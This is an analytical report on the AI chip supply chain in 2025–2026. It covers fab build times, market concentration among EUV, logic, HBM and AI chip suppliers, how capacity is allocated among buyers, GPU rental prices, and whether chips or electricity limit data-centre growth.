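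Contracts also run out before a new factory can pay for itself. A three-year contract signed on the day a company commits to an American fab would expire two months before the fab started its first wafers. In Taiwan, where construction is faster, the contract would have 16 months left at that point. So even a chipmaker with full order books has to rely on a forecast of demand in the 2030s when it decides to build.

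### TSMC's new factories

In September 2026, TSMC was building 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad, by far the largest addition to advanced logic capacity. It already has the process, staff and customers for them. The fabs it began in Taiwan in 2026 could start producing in 2028. But customers have already booked TSMC's 2 nm capacity through 2028, so a new buyer would gain little from the first of these fabs.

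TSMC plans to invest $165 billion in six fabs in Arizona. The first makes 4 nm chips, and TSMC expects to start mass production at the second in the second half of 2027. Customers had booked all of the fourth fab's capacity by spring 2026, before construction began. Blaschitz says construction costs twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan, but equipment makes up most of a fab's cost and is priced about the same everywhere. Exyte estimates that a Western fab costs only about 20 per cent more overall. For an AI company that is short of chips, the extra year and a half of waiting is a greater disadvantage than the higher cost.

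TSMC may also start making memory. According to Parekh, The Information reported in November that TSMC was drawing up plans for 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request. 3D DRAM stacks memory cells vertically, which would fit more of them on a wafer. TSMC did not deny the report. It made ordinary memory until 2008, and it could build a new plant or convert an existing one, as Micron plans to do with a Taiwanese site it bought for $1.8 billion. Volume production of 3D DRAM could still be years away, and the three large memory makers are working on it as well.

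### Samsung, Intel and older factories

Samsung can help meet demand sooner than a new company could because it already has advanced factories. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Chip supply chains shift* that by June 2026, Google, AMD, Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD were turning to Samsung because TSMC's lines were full. Samsung has agreed to make future chips for Tesla at a plant near Austin, Texas.

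A chip designer that switches from TSMC to Samsung has to redo the chip's physical layout for Samsung's process, then wait for the first wafers and for yields to improve. A company that chose Samsung in mid-2026 would probably not receive large numbers of chips before 2028, unless it had started the design earlier.

Intel has advanced fabs in Arizona, but it is unclear how well it could supply AI logic dies, because its best lines also make its own processors. Samsung and Intel depend on ASML for EUV machines, so they would compete with TSMC for the machines needed to expand.

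Chipmakers could also make AI chips on 7 nm lines, which can work without EUV. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out that Nvidia's 7 nm A100 performs about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as the B100, a recent Blackwell chip. He attributed part of the gap to the B100's better design. The world has many 7 nm wafers, so a new chip on that node might add a lot of computing power.

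Dylan Patel replied that comparing chips by the number of operations they can perform understates the gap between older and newer chips. Large models run on many chips at once, and data moves far more slowly between chips than within one. With a less dense process, the same work is spread over more chips, which spend more of their time waiting for data. He thinks 7 nm chips could become worthwhile if computing power grows scarce enough, but he considers this unlikely.

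### Terafab

Terafab is a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX to make their own chips in Texas for AI data centres, satellites, cars and robots. Elon Musk, who runs both companies, presented it in March 2026 as a factory for 2 nm chips. He said its output would eventually support 100 to 200 gigawatts of new computing capacity a year on Earth and a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) in space, but he gave no dates. *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas* (Carlson and Grush, 2026) notes that Musk has no background in chip production and a history of missing his own deadlines.

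The equipment Tesla has ordered so far is for a much smaller development facility in Austin, where engineers could develop a manufacturing process and test chips. *Tesla confirms equipment orders for TeraFab, targets in-house chip production* (Chen, 2026) reports that Musk confirmed these orders in July. *Musk's Terafab Scores 18 Year Intel Veteran As Foundry Manager* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the project has also hired a foundry manager who spent 18 years at Intel.

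Zafar puts the cost of the project at $55 billion, which would pay for two large fabs at Exyte's prices. *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026) puts the initial investment at $16.8 billion, which is less than the price of one such fab.

Terafab's announced output would take far more EUV machines than anyone can supply. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt of annual output, making 100 gigawatts of chips a year would take 350 machines, more than the whole industry has today. If Terafab bought its memory elsewhere and made only 3 nm-class logic, it would still need about 190, or nearly three years of ASML's output at the 2026 rate. Making a terawatt of chips a year, including memory, would take 3,500. Chips designed for less memory or simpler processes would lower these numbers, but not by enough to make a terawatt a year possible this decade.

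In October, Musk said Terafab aimed for volume production by the third quarter of 2028, but with "big error bars" on the date (Deccan Chronicle, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026). If design and permits began when he announced the project in March 2026, and the fab took the 38 months usual in America, it would produce its first wafers in May 2029. Good yields would follow in late 2029 or 2030, or later if a team new to chipmaking had to develop its own 2 nm process.

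Musk also says ASML and other toolmakers will speed up their deliveries to Terafab, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite*. That might help him meet his date. But ASML already expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028, so unless it can build extra machines, each early delivery to Terafab will delay a delivery to TSMC, Samsung or another chipmaker.

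## How concentrated the supply is and who gets the chips

ASML can choose which chipmakers expand because no other company sells EUV machines. At other stages of production, a buyer can turn to two or three large suppliers, or to one large supplier and a few small ones. Economists compare such markets with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the companies' market shares in per cent:

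HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A monopoly has an index of 100² = 10,000, and a market split equally among ten companies has an index of 10 × 10² = 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

### Market shares at each stage

For HBM, Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 per cent of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 (the shares add up to 101 because of rounding). So

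HHI = 50² + 33² + 18² = 2,500 + 1,089 + 324 ≈ 3,900,

the same as for about 2.6 equal companies. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 per cent and the index was about 4,800. It fell mainly because Samsung more than doubled its share.

Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (권, 2026) reports that the investment firm Bernstein put Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter at $8.7 billion and SK Hynix's at $7.6 billion, working from South Korea's regional export statistics. But Bernstein's growth rates imply that the two were already nearly level in the second quarter, when Counterpoint had SK Hynix 50 per cent larger than Samsung. Part of the apparent change is therefore probably due to a difference in method. If Micron kept its 18 per cent share, Bernstein's figures would give an index of about 3,700, so which of the two is ahead makes little difference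 to concentration.

The shares of chip designers are less certain. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) gives Nvidia about 70 per cent of the AI chip market. SentiSense's *Nvidia Dominates AI Chip Markets Amid Rising Demand*, a summary for investors, quotes an IDC estimate of 81 per cent for 2026. It also gives a range of 70 to 86 per cent, depending on what counts as an AI chip and whether the share is of revenue or units.

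Even without the rivals' shares, the leader's share s sets limits on the index. It is lowest, close to s², if the rivals are all tiny, and highest if there is only one:

s² < HHI ≤ s² + (100 − s)².

If Nvidia's share is 70 per cent, the index is between 4,900 and 5,800, and if it is 86 per cent, the index is between 7,400 and 7,600. The index is lower by Epoch AI's count of accelerators shipped by late 2025, because only about half of them were Nvidia's. With four rivals sharing the other half, it is between 3,100 and 5,000. Nvidia's share of revenue is larger than its share of units because its chips are more expensive than most.

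| Market | Largest companies | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML 100% | 10,000 |
| Advanced logic | TSMC about 90% | 8,100–8,200 |
| All contract chipmaking | TSMC over 60% | at least 3,600 |
| AI chip design | Nvidia 70–86% | 4,900–7,600 |
| HBM | SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33%, Micron 18% | 3,900 |
| All DRAM | Samsung 38%, SK Hynix 25%, Micron 24%, CXMT 10% | 2,750 |
| Installed AI computing power | Google about 25%, four other hyperscalers 46% | about 1,200 |

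TSMC also does most of the advanced packaging. ASE, Amkor and Intel do some too, and Nvidia used Amkor to package H200s for China. Packaging is therefore probably a little less concentrated than logic chip manufacturing.

The table also shows how much a company's market share depends on how the market is defined. TSMC has over 60 per cent of all contract chipmaking but nearly 90 per cent at the leading edge, according to IBTimes Australia. The narrower figure matters more to an AI chip designer, because chips like Rubin cannot be made on a ten-year-old production line. For memory, it is less clear which definition to use. A designer who needs HBM this year has three possible suppliers, but over several years a maker of ordinary DRAM can convert its lines or learn to make HBM. CXMT, a Chinese company with no measurable share of HBM, went from 4 to 10 per cent of all DRAM revenue in a year.

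South Korean companies had 83 per cent of HBM revenue, so the concentration index is about 7,200 when counted by country, compared with 3,900 by company. The country figure is more useful for risks such as a war or a power cut, which can stop several companies at once.

### Whether custom chips help

Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all design their own accelerators. Servers with such custom chips were expected to make up 27.8 per cent of AI server shipments in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That would be up from about 24 per cent in 2025, based on the growth rates it gives of 44.6 per cent for custom chips and 16.1 per cent for GPUs.

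This reduces concentration among designers, but TSMC makes the chips of all five hyperscalers as well as Nvidia's. Suppose one designer has 80 per cent of the market, another has 20, and TSMC makes all the chips. The design index is 6,800. If four designers later have 25 per cent each, the index falls to 2,500, but a fault at TSMC would still halt production for all four. The custom chips also need HBM from the same three companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI all use Broadcom as a design partner, as Channel Insider's *Broadcom AI Chip Revenue Jumps 221% as Custom Silicon Challenges Nvidia* describes.

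Custom chips do affect prices. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8 per cent for the quarter to October 2026, so the chips and systems it sold for $100 cost it about $25. A company that designs its own chip saves part of the other $75, after paying its engineers and Broadcom. It can afford more chips, or bid more for wafers and memory. As more designers bid for the same wafers, some of Nvidia's bargaining power passes to TSMC and the memory makers, but the number of chips stays about the same.

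### What the loss of one supplier would stop

The index is a poor guide to how soon a supplier's failure would reach users. If ASML stopped delivering, chipmakers would still have 250 to 300 EUV machines, so their output would stop growing long before it fell. If SK Hynix stopped, about half the HBM supply would disappear, and AI chip output might fall by up to half once stocks ran out, although Samsung and Micron could convert some ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. If TSMC's plants in Taiwan stopped, most of the world's AI chip production would end within weeks.

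The effect on AI computing power depends on how fast the stock was growing. Suppose the world has 100 units installed and factories are due to deliver another 150 in the next year, in line with recent growth. Suppose also that 85 per cent of those deliveries depend on Taiwan. That is an assumption, a little below TSMC's 90 per cent share of advanced logic because TSMC also makes 4 nm chips in Arizona. If the Taiwanese plants stop at the start of the year, then

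installed at the end of the year = 100 + 0.15 × 150 = 122.5,

compared with the 250 that AI companies had planned for. If production elsewhere stays at that level for a second year, the stock reaches 145 instead of 625, less than a quarter of the plan. The first year might go somewhat better, because finished chips in warehouses and on ships would still arrive. It could also go worse, since dies from Arizona are of no use until a plant outside Taiwan packages them with memory.

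Today's chatbots and coding agents would keep running on the chips already in service, but little capacity would be left for new users or larger models. Prices would presumably rise sharply, because many companies would have contracted for capacity that never arrived.

Recovery would be slow because a new fab in America takes more than three years to produce its first wafers. eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure* (2026) describes TSMC's investment in Arizona as a hedge that does not immediately replace Taiwan. In *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Brackett (2026) judges that early policy measures are far from removing the risk. Brackett recommends that Congress extend its incentives for advanced packaging, which a country also needs in order to make AI chips without Taiwan.

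### Why a few large makers expand slowly

Construction time delays any chipmaker, but a large one has a further reason to hold back. When it adds output, the market price falls, and it earns less on everything it already sells. Suppose a company with a fraction s of the market adds output equal to 1 per cent of world supply, and that this lowers the price by k per cent. Its revenue rises only if, roughly,

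s × k < 1.

Samsung has 38 per cent of DRAM revenue, so the extra output raises its revenue only if k is below about 2.6. CXMT has 10 per cent, so its revenue rises as long as k is below 10. A new factory can therefore be a good investment for a small competitor even when the same factory would be a bad one for the market leader.

Recent figures fit this, though not conclusively. CXMT has grown, and the Taiwanese maker Nanya increased its DRAM revenue by 60 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, while the whole market grew by 24.5 per cent (박, 2026, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*). But Nanya gained largely because the big three had moved to newer products, leaving older kinds of DRAM in short supply. DRAM revenue at SK Hynix, one of the big three, rose by 43 per cent in the same quarter, mostly because of higher prices.

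The large makers can afford to build. Hsiao (2026) reports in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand* that SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80 per cent in the third quarter. TechInsights, in *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* (2026), expects the three large makers to earn about $1.7 trillion in operating income from DRAM between 2026 and 2028. Profits this high would attract many new companies if the market were easy to enter, but none has yet appeared in Counterpoint's figures for HBM.

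Long contracts give memory makers less reason to hold back on adding capacity, because a maker that has already fixed its prices loses less when the market price falls. Combined with the makers' current investment plans, this suggests that the time it takes to build capacity is now a bigger obstacle than reluctance to add it. In 2023 and 2024, reluctance was probably the bigger obstacle.

### How sellers choose their customers

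TSMC has ruled out sudden large price rises, so at its current prices customers order more wafers than it can make, and it must decide whose orders to fill. Being willing to pay does not guarantee a customer supply. According to CNAS, Nvidia and Broadcom, two of TSMC's largest customers, reportedly asked for more capacity and were turned down.

A long record of steady orders helps a buyer get chips. CNAS says TSMC reserves capacity for customers such as Apple, even when others would pay more, as a hedge in case demand for AI collapses. But Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" that clearly favours AI companies over makers of consumer electronics in 2026. AI chips bring in more money because they have larger dies and need more complicated packaging, and AI developers have committed to buying computing power for years ahead, while phone sales have stopped growing. Both accounts can be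 true if Apple keeps much of the capacity it already had and most of the new capacity goes to AI.

Customers can also move up the queue by taking on the chipmaker's risk. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in a single quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). In August, memory alone accounted for $160 billion, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* reported. To see how large the total is, compare it with what Nvidia spends on the goods it sells:

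quarterly cost of goods = $115.8 billion × (1 − 0.748) ≈ $29 billion,

$390 billion ÷ $29 billion ≈ 13 quarters.

Nvidia has thus promised to buy enough supplies to last more than three years at its present rate, or a shorter time if it keeps growing. Few other companies could make such a promise, and a supplier that accepts it has less left for other customers. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts Nvidia's combined commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

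Long-term contracts determine what memory buyers pay as well as how early they are supplied. SK Hynix has such agreements with 14 major customers. About half of all DRAM purchases are now made under long-term contracts with a price cap, according to TrendForce figures reported by 박. Buyers without such a contract bear more of any price increase. If the average price rises by 12 per cent in a quarter and caps limit the increase on the contracted half to 4 per cent, the price of the other half has to rise by 20 per cent.

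Chip designers then decide how to use the wafers they receive. CNAS reports that when sales of H200s to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved its TSMC capacity to Rubin, for which OpenAI, Google and others had confirmed orders. Nvidia also decides which customers get new products early. Its first Rubin racks went to three large cloud companies (Google, Microsoft and Oracle) and two smaller ones (CoreWeave and Nebius).

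The cloud companies then divide their chips among competing uses. Google has to split its chips among its AI researchers, its search engine and advertising, and outside customers such as Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, says the most intense discussions inside the company are about which team gets computing power.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

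At the end of 2025 Google owned computing power equal to about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Its own TPUs provided almost 4 million of that, so Google owes its lead to chips it did not have to buy from Nvidia. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the total, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or those they rent abroad.

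If the other four hyperscalers split their 46 per cent equally, the index for ownership would be 25² + 4 × 11.5² ≈ 1,150, plus a little for smaller owners. Their shares are unequal, so the index is somewhat higher, but ownership is still far less concentrated than chip manufacturing.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts some chips as belonging to one company even though outside investors own part of them. Its totals leave out Meta's and Microsoft's custom chips, which Epoch AI says are few compared with Google's and Amazon's.

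Owning chips is not the only way to get them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, yet they were among the largest users at the end of 2025:

| AI developer | Computing power used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
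| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five add up to about 6.1 million, or roughly 30 per cent of all the computing power delivered by then. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. If the world's stock grew 2.5-fold a year, it grew about sixfold over the same time, so OpenAI's share nearly tripled while chips were often scarce.

Nvidia's sales seem to be spreading to more buyers. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre sales. Sales to everyone else, including specialist AI clouds, nearly tripled in a year to $47.5 billion. The growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share fell from about 69 per cent to 56 per cent. That fall overstates how far access has widened, because Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also rent from specialist clouds, and Google and Amazon are putting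 more of their money into their own chips.

### Who has to wait

Small buyers have had the most trouble. In early 2026 Chiam and colleagues asked every specialist AI cloud they knew for a small cluster of GPUs and found that customers had already reserved everything. A start-up that cannot get a cluster can still pay to use someone else's model, but it cannot easily train its own. eWeek expects ordinary businesses to face longer waits for reserved capacity and less predictable prices.

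Universities have even less to offer a supplier. CNAS reports that the National AI Research Resource, the American government's programme to give researchers access to computing power, received $30 million for 2026, while the hyperscalers planned to invest about $690 billion. At the H100's original price of $34,000, $30 million would buy about 880 chips and leave nothing for servers or electricity. OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. CNAS makes the comparison to argue for a larger budget, but ten times the money would still leave researchers with a tiny share.

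Large companies also have to wait, but they have more alternatives. Meta is keeping some older data centres in use for longer because it cannot buy new servers fast enough. Chiam and colleagues suggest that phone makers that cannot get 3 nm wafers can keep selling last year's chip or move straight to 2 nm, but neither option helps them find memory.

Makers of cars and robots need few wafers by comparison. If 100,000 robots each need one 400 mm² logic die, and a wafer yields 117 good dies, the robots need about 850 wafers in total. That is roughly 0.2 per cent of what TSMC made at 3 nm in the last quarter of 2025. TSMC could supply these wafers without much effect on AI data centres, but a young robot company has no long record of orders and little money to pay in advance.

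Most such companies can avoid TSMC's queue by buying a ready-made onboard computer from a larger firm such as Nvidia, which then has to decide how much of its wafer and memory supply to use for these computers. Sales at Nvidia's edge computing business, which presumably includes its chips for cars and robots, grew by 42 per cent in a year to $8.2 billion in the quarter to October 2026. That was much slower than the growth in its data-centre sales, but fast enough to suggest that Nvidia has not cut these customers off.

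## Signs of shortage in data centres, and whether chips or electricity cause it

Between late 2025 and spring 2026, rental prices for old chips rose instead of falling, cloud companies ran out of chips to rent, AI services rationed their users, and developers held back products they could not serve. A real shortage should produce these signs. Full order books at TSMC and Nvidia do not prove a shortage, because a company can order chips it will never need. By November 2026, some owners of chips were looking for customers again.

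These signs also don't show that chips are the cause. Someone who rents an H100 gets a chip that is already installed, cooled and supplied with electricity, so the rent can rise when chips, electricity or the facilities to house and cool them are scarce.

### The price of renting a chip

Cloud companies rent out chips at hourly rates, under contracts lasting from an hour to five years. The hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Until late 2025, most people in the business had expected H100 rents to fall steeply as the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived.

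SemiAnalysis gets these prices from a monthly survey of more than 100 cloud companies, buyers and sellers, and checks them against actual deals, including some it arranged itself. Prices for one-year contracts react quickly to a shortage. The large AI developers rent most of their chips for four or five years, and when they need more, they compete with smaller customers for shorter contracts.

The rise looks less dramatic over a longer period. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* starts in the first half of 2023, when one-year H100 contracts typically cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour. By April 2026 the range was $2.10 to $2.70, the highest since early 2024 but below the 2023 level. CNAS wrote in May 2026 that an H100 cost more to rent than several years earlier, which is not true of these contracts.

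Prices for later in 2026 come from other indexes. Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, priced the H100 at $3.28 on 7 September, up 22 per cent in a month, according to 정 (2026) in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Its price for the newer B200 had more than doubled in the spring, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). In October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gave a price based on completed rentals, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives "implied" prices for late November.

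| Date | H100 ($/hour) | B200 ($/hour) | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.70 | – | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis |
| Early March 2026 | – | 2.31 | Ornn index, from Tunguz |
| March 2026 | 2.35 | – | One-year contracts, SemiAnalysis |
| Late April 2026 | – | 4.95 | Ornn index, from Tunguz |
| 7 September 2026 | 3.28 | 6.75 | Ornn index, from 정 |
| 16 October 2026 | 2.74 | – | Completed rentals, from EconoTimes |
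| 28 November 2026 | 2.95 | 9.52 | "Implied" prices, from EconoTimes |

The indexes measure different things, so the rows do not form a single series. In mid-March, the data company Silicon Data put the B200's price at just over $5, more than twice Ornn's price from earlier that month. In mid-October, completed H100 rentals averaged $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

Advertised prices can also be slow to react. According to SemiAnalysis, cloud companies keep their list price for on-demand chips fixed for long periods and change it only when too many chips are idle or none are left. Silicon Data (2025) launched its H100 index with 3.5 million prices from rental platforms, and adjusts it for differences between the systems on offer. SemiAnalysis combines market prices with its survey in an hourly index that gives the hyperscalers more weight and excludes implausible jumps.

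Changes within one index are more reliable than comparisons between indexes. 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* reports that Silicon Data's spot price for the B200, the price of renting at short notice, was 28 per cent higher in November than in May. Twelve-month contracts rose by 22 per cent and 24-month contracts by 14 per cent. If both contract rates were $100 in May, they were $122 and $114 in November. With the first year priced at $122, a two-year average of $114 implies about $106 for the second year. Customers were apparently paying extra to get chips immediately and expected the shortage to ease within a year or so.

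The H100 may also be holding its value for a reason other than a shortage of new chips. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, keep older chips useful. It finds that an open-weight model completes a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. That could explain steady demand for H100s, but not why the price of the B200, a much newer chip, has risen faster.

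### From sold out to unsold

In early 2026, half the providers that SemiAnalysis asked for a cluster of just 64 H100s or H200s had nothing left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some were paying $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market. Others renewed H100 contracts, in some cases until 2028, at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis helps AI developers find chips to rent, so it knows this market well but also gains from interest in it.

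Expensive memory made the rental shortage worse. In January, server makers raised prices by much more than their costs had risen, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected to earn enough from them.

Hoarding probably made the shortage worse too. Customers who had on-demand chips refused to give them up, even at higher prices. Suppose customers rent all 100 chips in a market but need only 90, and keep the other ten in case they cannot get them back later. A newcomer who wants five chips finds none. When the customers stop worrying about a shortage, they return the ten spare chips and the newcomer takes five, leaving five unrented. The market has gone from sold out to oversupplied, even though the number of chips in use has risen from 90 to 95.

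A surplus of AI servers may have built up in autumn 2026. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported in late November that it had appeared suddenly, over a few weeks. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to get rid of rented servers. Parekh wrote on 30 November that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11. He expected new American limits on Chinese companies' use of chips abroad to free up more chips.

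Prices do not yet show a general collapse. In the last week of November the price of the B300 fell by 5.7 per cent to $10.85, but the prices of the H100, H200 and B200 rose. SpaceX's new rent is close to the B300's price, so its earlier rent may simply have been too high. The H200's 14.7 per cent rise in that one week suggests that a few deals can move these prices a long way. Silicon Data's comparison of November with May would also not reveal a fall that began in the autumn.

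The surplus is hard to reconcile with TSMC's statement in October that demand was still far ahead of supply, but both could be true if some buyers rented too much for 2026 and are still ordering for 2027. TSMC is filling orders for chips that will reach data centres months later, while rents reflect what customers need today.

### Rationing and delayed launches

On 6 November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company and others had to limit how much customers could use their products. He also said they were holding back new features and models because of a "severe compute constraint".

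On 26 March 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude users on the free, Pro and Max plans would reach the usage limit for each five-hour session sooner on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time. Anthropic left its weekly limits unchanged, so subscribers could still do as much over the week if they moved some of their use to other times.

That is a sensible response to a shortage at the busiest hours. If a service can handle 100 requests a second but gets 120 in the morning and 60 at night, persuading users to move 20 of them from morning to night lets it serve everyone without more chips. The new limits therefore show that Anthropic was short of capacity at its peak, but not that it lacked chips for the week as a whole.

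Despite the shortage, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the four months to April 2026. If its computing power grew about 1.6-fold in that time, as fast as OpenAI's had grown, its revenue per unit of computing power roughly doubled. It may have moved chips from research to serving paying customers, or sold more valuable work.

Some rationing is invisible to users. CNAS points out that a company short of computing power can also raise prices, cut research, train smaller models or offer a worse service. Customers may notice less thorough answers without knowing why. Counting only announced limits therefore understates the amount of rationing.

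The launch delays reported in autumn 2026 were in China. EconoTimes reported that Z.AI might not release its GLM-5.5 model until 2027, though it had been expected in November. The outlet linked the possible delay to American limits on access to computing power, so this is poor evidence that factories are making too few chips.

### What executives say

CNAS collected 16 statements about shortages from leaders of AI companies and their suppliers, made between October 2025 and April 2026. The statements are not fully independent evidence, because some of the speakers benefit if others believe there is a shortage. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that OpenAI and Anthropic would earn four times as much with twice the computing power, but Nvidia sells the chips they would need. Developers raising money for data centres want investors to believe that customers are waiting. CNAS itself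 uses the shortage to argue against exporting chips to China.

Cloud companies also have motives to report a shortage, since it helps justify heavy spending and explain away any disappointing growth. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told investors in October 2025 that demand had again exceeded supply. Andy Jassy of Amazon said in February 2026 that his company could grow faster if it had all the supply it could use. These statements are still some evidence of a shortage, because a company that misleads investors risks being sued.

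Statements about which input is short are more useful, because executives who only wanted to stress demand would have no need to change which input they named, as OpenAI's did. In February 2026, Altman said the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. In March, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said it was memory and had been power in the past.

C.C. Wei of TSMC said in January that the bottleneck was his company's wafer supply, not electricity. He had little to gain from blaming TSMC, but he was partly relaying what his customers had told him. Those customers, the chip designers, wanted more wafers and had no reason to tell TSMC that their own customers were also waiting for electricity.

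### The case for electricity

CNAS agrees that electricity was the most common limit in 2024 and 2025. Microsoft still described energy as its main concern in late 2025. A new data centre may have to wait years for a grid connection because the local network needs new lines and transformers or many other projects applied first.

Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, estimated how long it takes to go from approval of a data centre to running chips:

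| Country | Months |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

These are rough medians for large projects, including sites that generate their own electricity. A grid connection alone can take longer. In Scotland it takes about three years, and elsewhere in Britain it can take five or more. Individual projects vary widely. OpenAI had the first 147 megawatts of its data centre in Abilene, Texas, running within 13 months. The American company Colt opened a 100-megawatt site in Mumbai six years after buying the land.

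The study also modelled the costs and revenue of a 100-megawatt American data centre over 12 years. It found that opening a year late would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of the data centre's value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million, and a 20 per cent tariff on servers from Taiwan would cost $172 million. A company would therefore do better to pay double for electricity than to wait a year for it.

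The model assumes that the data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. By SemiAnalysis' figures, 100 megawatts is enough for about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, so

revenue per chip per hour = $200 million ÷ (48,000 × 730 hours) ≈ $5.70.

That is in line with B200 rental prices in spring 2026. A year's delay costs much less than a year's revenue because the data centre still earns most of that money later.

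The $550 million is a good measure of how much speed is worth, but it does not show that electricity is the scarcest input, because the owner would lose the same year of revenue if the building were ready on time and the chips arrived a year late. The country figures are better evidence, because chips cost about the same everywhere and a chip shortage would not make Germany slower than Texas.

Electricity is also easier to buy quickly than TSMC's wafers, which companies can't always get by paying more. In the study's American example, electricity costs less than 5 per cent of revenue, so a company can afford to install gas turbines or other generators on site instead of waiting for grid power. But generators can be scarce too, and SemiAnalysis found that gas turbine prices had also jumped by early 2026.

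### The case for chips

Chiam and colleagues argued in March 2026 that the industry's shortage had shifted from packaging and electricity to advanced logic and memory chips. In May, CNAS expected chips to remain the tightest limit for at least another year. Both rely heavily on evidence from chip suppliers and their customers, much of it about factories that were already full.

What companies do with their old chips is more independent evidence. A company short of electricity should want to replace them, because newer ones do far more work with the same power. In Artificial Analysis' test, a GB300 served 57.5 coding agents and an H200 served 1.4. SemiAnalysis' figure of 24,000 GB300s for 50 megawatts works out to about 2.1 kilowatts each. If an H200 needs half as much,

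GB300: 57.5 ÷ 2.1 ≈ 27 agents per kilowatt,

H200: 1.4 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.3 agents per kilowatt.

The test somewhat exaggerates the gap, but even if the real difference is a tenth as large, replacing the H200s would double the number of agents a site could serve with the same electricity. The H100 is a similar chip with less memory, so customers who renewed H100 contracts until 2028 were keeping power-inefficient chips, which makes sense if they could not get enough new ones.

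Companies can have other reasons to keep old chips. An older building may lack the liquid cooling that a GB300 rack needs, and a small company may be unable to afford new chips even if they are available. SemiAnalysis says an H100 can still be the best value for many training jobs. The renewals are therefore strong evidence that electricity was not the only limit, but weaker evidence that chips were the only one.

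### Why companies give different answers

A company's limit depends on what it has already bought. If a megawatt is enough for 480 chips, then

chips running = min(chips delivered, megawatts ready × 480).

Suppose company A has 300 megawatts ready, enough for 144,000 chips, but has received only 100,000. Company B has received 70,000 chips but has only 100 megawatts, enough for 48,000. Together they can run 148,000 chips, 100,000 at A and 48,000 at B. A would truthfully say that it needs more chips, and B that it needs more electricity.

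If B can put its other 22,000 chips in A's empty space, all 170,000 chips run and there is still room for another 22,000. Chips are then the limit for the two companies together, even though B was short of electricity. Such deals are not always possible, because the space may be in the wrong country or may not suit B's chips. But the more companies rent space and computing power from each other, the less one company's complaint shows about the whole market.

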